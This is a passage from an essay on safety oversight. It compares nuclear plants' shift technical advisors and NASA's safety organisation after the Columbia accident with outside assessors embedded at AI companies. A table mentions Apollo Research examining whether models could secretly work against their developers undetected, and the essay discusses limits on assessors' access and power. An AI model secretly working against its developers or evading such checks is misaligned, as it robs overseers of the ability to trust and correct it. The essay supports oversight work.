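David Ward, another member, wanted shift supervisors to have engineering degrees, so that the person with the knowledge also had the authority. He thought a separate advisor would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency, and that an engineering department always on call could give deeper support than one engineer. The staff accepted that a senior operator doing both jobs would find it harder to keep an independent view, but thought the crew would be more willing to listen to that operator.

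Ebersole worried that a supervisor would be too busy to consider the whole situation, while Ward worried that a crew would ignore good advice. Either could happen, and which is worse depends on the people involved.

### What the plants chose

In October 1985 the NRC's commissioners let each plant either keep a separate advisor or have one of the senior operators already required on every shift also do the advisor's job, provided that operator had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. The commissioners preferred the combined role.

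Most plants did not follow that preference. In a May 1991 staff survey, whose results are enclosed in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (Partlow, 1992), 79 reactors had a separate advisor and 32 relied entirely on the combined role.

The survey results don't include the plants' reasons, but one may have been a shortage of suitable operators. Covering a job day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or training. A plant that combined the roles saved at least four salaries, but it needed at least that many senior operators with degrees. Hiring young engineers as advisors was probably quicker than putting experienced operators through university.

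In 1989 the commissioners considered requiring degrees for all senior operators. They decided only to encourage plants to help staff earn them, and operators still don't need a degree.

### How well each arrangement worked

The 1991 survey and the NRC's studies of recent incidents are the best available evaluation. They found problems with both arrangements.

Separate advisors were often not really part of the crew. At 15 reactors, their duties did not include both reading the plant's logs and joining the shift handover, so an advisor might not know the state of the plant when an emergency began. Many plants trained advisors apart from the crews they would advise. At several, staff appeared to have little confidence in their advisor.

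At 20 of the 79 reactors, the advisor was on call and spent much of the time outside the control room. These advisors generally had to reach the control room within ten minutes, and some worked 24-hour shifts and slept at the plant. At Three Mile Island, an advisor who took ten minutes would have arrived too late to stop the operators from cutting back the emergency water but early enough to save the core, which stayed covered with water for more than an hour and a half after the accident began. However, the advisor would have had to persuade the crew that it had already made a serious mistake.

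Combining the roles solved the trust problem but created a workload problem. When a senior operator became the advisor, the remaining crew could have barely enough people to read out procedures, work the controls and direct the response. Some plants also gave the advisor extra tasks, such as notifying the authorities. NRC staff concluded that it could be hard to help command the crew and assess the "big picture" at the same time.

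Separate advisors could be pulled away too. In June 1991 lightning cut off outside power and normal telephone service at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts. Once the reactor was stable, the supervisor sent the advisor to another part of the site to report to the plant manager on a telephone that still worked. At Vermont Yankee, the advisor's job in a fire was to lead the fire brigade, which the plant's owner thought was the best use of the advisor's knowledge. NRC staff objected that a fire could cause a reactor emergency that needed an advisor, but they took no action while they reviewed the policy.

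The staff also noted that advisors who reported outside the operations department might be more objective, though crews might be less willing to accept them. NASA faced a similar question about independence after the Columbia accident.

This evidence is useful for finding problems, but it can't show which arrangement was safer. According to the NRC, the incident study teams usually spent one to three days at a site, interviewing staff and collecting records. Nobody assigned plants to an arrangement at random, and plants that already had well-educated operators were probably more likely to combine the roles. Serious accidents were also far too rare to compare between the two arrangements.

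The distinction has since blurred. Doane reports that many plants now fill the advisor's job with a licensed senior operator, although the rules don't require the advisor to have an operator's licence. These advisors know both the theory and the plant, whichever they learned first.

### Reactors approved without an advisor

In May 2021 the NRC approved a plan from NuScale, which designs small reactors, to run a plant of up to 12 of them with three licensed operators and no advisor (Shaver, 2021, *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report*). A company that wants to use the plan still needs exemptions from the ordinary staffing rules.

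The main reason was the reactor's design. In any accident the plant must be designed to withstand, automatic systems keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours without human action. For more extreme accidents, NuScale identified two important operator actions, both fairly simple. Control room systems also perform much of an advisor's work by continuously checking the functions that keep the reactor safe and directing operators to the right procedure. The procedures are based on what the instruments show, so operators can respond correctly without first working out the cause.

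NuScale also tested the plan. According to the NRC, it first put six-person crews that included an advisor through difficult scenarios in a simulator. It then listed the advisor's tasks, found that most of them duplicated the control room supervisor's, and gave the rest to other crew members. Later, it repeated the scenarios with three-person crews. NRC staff watched recordings of these later tests and agreed that the smaller crew performed well and was not overloaded.

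Simulator tests can include only emergencies that somebody has thought of, and the operators at Three Mile Island failed in an emergency their training had not prepared them for. The NRC answers that a NuScale crew facing something unexpected would have plenty of time to call an engineer.

The NRC has since applied similar thinking to other designs in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors issued in March 2026. Under these rules, a plant must explain how its operators will get engineering help, in all conditions, with a situation that their training and procedures don't cover, but it doesn't need an engineer on every shift. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the text of the rule, defines that help as coming from someone who has a suitable degree or engineer's licence and is also familiar with the operation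 of that particular plant. Plants under the older rules must still train shift technical advisors, according to the NRC.

### What carries over to AI companies

Reactor operators run a machine that other people designed, whereas ML engineers often build the models they run and may understand them better than anyone else in the company. The engineers are more likely to lack knowledge of how a model could cause harm. The nuclear case is therefore more useful for deciding how a safety specialist should work with engineers than for deciding which of them to train.

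A virologist or safety engineer who sees a model only just before its release is in much the same position as an on-call advisor. They might do better if they followed the model's training each week and took part in incident exercises with the engineers, so that the engineers knew them before hearing bad news from them. An ML engineer trained in safety, by contrast, may have to both get a product working again when it goes wrong and judge whether the fault is dangerous, and the repair is likely to crowd out the safety judgment. A company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who will stay out of the repair work.

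NuScale's test is also worth copying. A company that brings in specialists "until the engineers are trained" could list what the specialists do, give those tasks to engineers, and see how the engineers handle past incidents or models with planted faults. Without such a test, the company may be as unsure as the NRC was about when the temporary arrangement should end.

Giving ML engineers the preparation that reactor operators get would be much harder. Water boils according to the same laws in every reactor, so an advisor's knowledge stays useful for decades, but a new model may fail in ways that earlier ones did not. Operators must pass an NRC examination, and no comparable licence exists for ML engineers. Operators also practise on full-scale copies of their control rooms and spend every sixth week retraining there or in classrooms, according to *Nuclear Worker Training* by the Union of Concerned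 Scientists, a US advocacy group. An AI company can rehearse failures it already understands, but it can't realistically simulate one that nobody has discovered.

AI companies also cannot assume they will have 72 hours to find an expert, because an AI agent with access to email or live computer systems could do damage within minutes. A company that keeps its specialists on call therefore needs engineers who are willing and able to stop the agent before the specialists arrive.

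## NASA's safety organisation after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air got in and melted the wing's aluminium structure. NASA engineers had suspected a danger but couldn't get the pictures they needed to measure it.

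### Three requests for pictures

Cameras filmed the strike, but none had a clear view of the impact. On 17 January, the day after launch, the engineers who study launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for military pictures of the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, other managers decided it was not a safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

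Boeing engineers worked through the weekend, using a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. Earlier tests of Crater had used debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. But some parts of the wing were much more vulnerable than others, so the engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit.

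On 21 January a contractor's manager asked NASA, on the engineers' behalf, about pictures. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, then agreed to make its own request. Its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a manager in the engineering department to ask if they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Mission managers had taken little part in the team's work, so the team did not go through the usual mission channels. As a result, managers tended to see the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

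The next morning Hale asked the military to start planning. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. She also thought nothing could be done about any damage. The Board later concluded that another shuttle might have reached the crew in time if managers had known about the damage early enough.

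The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase most of them could not explain when the Board asked. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was bad. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and quoted NASA's safety posters. He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

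On 24 January the team reported that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. A manager summarised this at a meeting of Ham's team without the engineers' charts. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

### What the safety staff did

NASA's most senior safety official, Bryan O'Connor, had asked for an assessment of the foam hazard before an earlier flight. Managers then classed foam as an accepted risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

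During Columbia's mission, a safety representative from a contractor joined the Debris Assessment Team on 20 January. Two days later Mike Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, called O'Connor and Mark Erminger, a safety official at the Johnson Space Center, about the possible request for pictures. Erminger had heard that the strike was "in-family", meaning similar to earlier ones. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers, and neither he nor Erminger did anything to get the pictures.

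Safety staff also attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the strike, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. One safety contractor asked the team's safety representative whether the analysis was good enough, was told it was, and did not pursue the matter. The Board concluded that safety staff who did not speak up could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job.

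The Board attributed this to how shuttle safety was organised, not to timid individuals. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. If they objected in a meeting, the other side nearly always had more information. They could either approve the engineers' work without much scrutiny or start an argument they were likely to lose.

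After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. Each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to that centre's director.

### Knowledge without authority

Columbia's safety staff were responsible for objecting but could not test the engineering themselves. Rocha's team could test it, and saw the danger, but had no power to order pictures or delay the landing. Rocha already knew what should happen, so more safety training would have helped him little. The safety staff would have been better able to ask why anyone trusted the Crater model with such a large piece of foam if they'd had more engineering training, but they would still have depended on the programme for money.

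An AI company could have either problem. A virologist who sees only the product team's summary of a test is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff. An ML engineer who finds alarming behaviour in a model when their manager has promised a release date is closer to Rocha. Safety staff therefore need independence as well as a suitable background.

Technical background still mattered at NASA. Managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's tiles, who thought the foam had caused only a repair problem. But he was not an expert on reinforced carbon-carbon, the material used in the wing's front edge, and nobody checked the limits of his expertise. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked an alignment researcher whether a model's advice on viruses was dangerous.

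Rocha's own team had found no clear danger in its analysis, and by 26 January Rocha felt more comfortable with the result. More authority would have got the team its pictures, but without them, even a team with more authority might not have led anyone to overrule the decision to land.

Accident investigators know which warning turned out to be right. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, and engineers presumably raised many concerns that were not borne out. The Board's account is strong evidence of how a warning got lost, but much weaker evidence of how often a more powerful safety organisation would have stopped work unnecessarily.

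### A technical authority outside the programme

Warwick reported that the Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA was to carry out before flying again. One was to create an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

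The power over waivers matters because of how NASA came to accept the foam. Under the shuttle's original requirements, no debris was supposed to hit it, yet foam kept coming off, and each safe landing made the next flight easier to justify. Managers responsible for the schedule could approve that reasoning. Ham herself called the justification for an earlier flight "lousy". Under the Board's plan, someone not responsible for the schedule would have had to agree to any such justification.

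NASA has since given some of its engineering and safety staff this kind of authority. Their funding comes from outside the programme, and they can take a disagreement with the programme's manager up a separate reporting chain, as far as NASA's administrator.

In 2003 NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, where experienced engineers from many disciplines run their own tests and analyses of other programmes' problems. A safety official who doubts a result can now ask for a second one. Without analysts, a technical authority would have to rely on the programme's own analysis for most questions. The centre's analysts can advise a programme but don't run it.

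The Return to Flight Task Group, an independent panel, judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 urgent recommendations, according to BTW Media. The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, still lost a large piece of foam from its tank. The panel's verdict is a weak test of the new organisation. According to the Board's summary on Spaceflight Now, most of the urgent recommendations concerned physical matters such as foam, cameras and repairs in orbit, and most of the recommendations on organisation could wait. NASA needed only a detailed plan for the technical authority before flying, and a plan can't show whether an engineer like Rocha would now get the pictures under pressure.

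### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different remedy and brought in assessors from other organisations. Both companies linked this to the White House Accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. Evaluators must understand how tests of a model can go wrong and must not own shares in the company they evaluate.

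Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

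| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can redact confidential information |
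| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

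OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

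The restriction on conversations looks especially damaging in light of Columbia, where the most important concerns were in informal emails and conversations between colleagues. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. An engineer who won't go over a manager's head is unlikely to talk to Apollo on those terms.

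thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but other staff may draw their own conclusions from the firings.

Funding is another weak point, as it was at NASA. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, another of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, since Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority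 it gives METR and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

The reported terms cover what assessors may see and publish, but give them no power to stop a training run or a release. This is a big difference from NASA's technical authority. Columbia broke up 16 days after launch, so a critical report months later would not have saved the crew.

Publishing can still make a company's account harder to trust. In November METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much its AI development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. The company described this review as separate from the new embedded work.

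### What independence costs

Independent reviewers usually know less about the work than the people doing it. The engineers who best understood the foam strike worked for the shuttle programme or its contractors. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because METR's evaluators may also work with other companies. It would have less reason to withhold those details from its own staff. Reviewers also need time to use the access they are given. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents.

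Staff could rotate between building and reviewing, so that reviewers have recent experience of the work. NASA did something like this when it chose Ralph Roe as the first head of its Engineering and Safety Center. Roe had run the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight, and was one of the managers who had said there was no need for pictures of the possible damage. He knew the shuttle very well and had seen at first hand how a programme can dismiss a warning. But an engineer with a concern might reasonably have wondered how sympathetic he would be.

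Reviewers who expect to return to a product team also have a reason not to upset its manager. A company could reduce this pressure by having someone other than that manager decide their next job and pay, and by not letting them review their own earlier work. Outside assessors may also hope for a job at the company. OpenAI's terms for them include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

Rotation is much easier for ML engineers than for most safety specialists. An engineer can spend a year reviewing models and then go back to building them, but a virologist can't train models without first learning a great deal of ML. Relying on rotation alone would fill a company's review team with ML engineers, so the company would also need permanent posts for threat experts and safety engineers.
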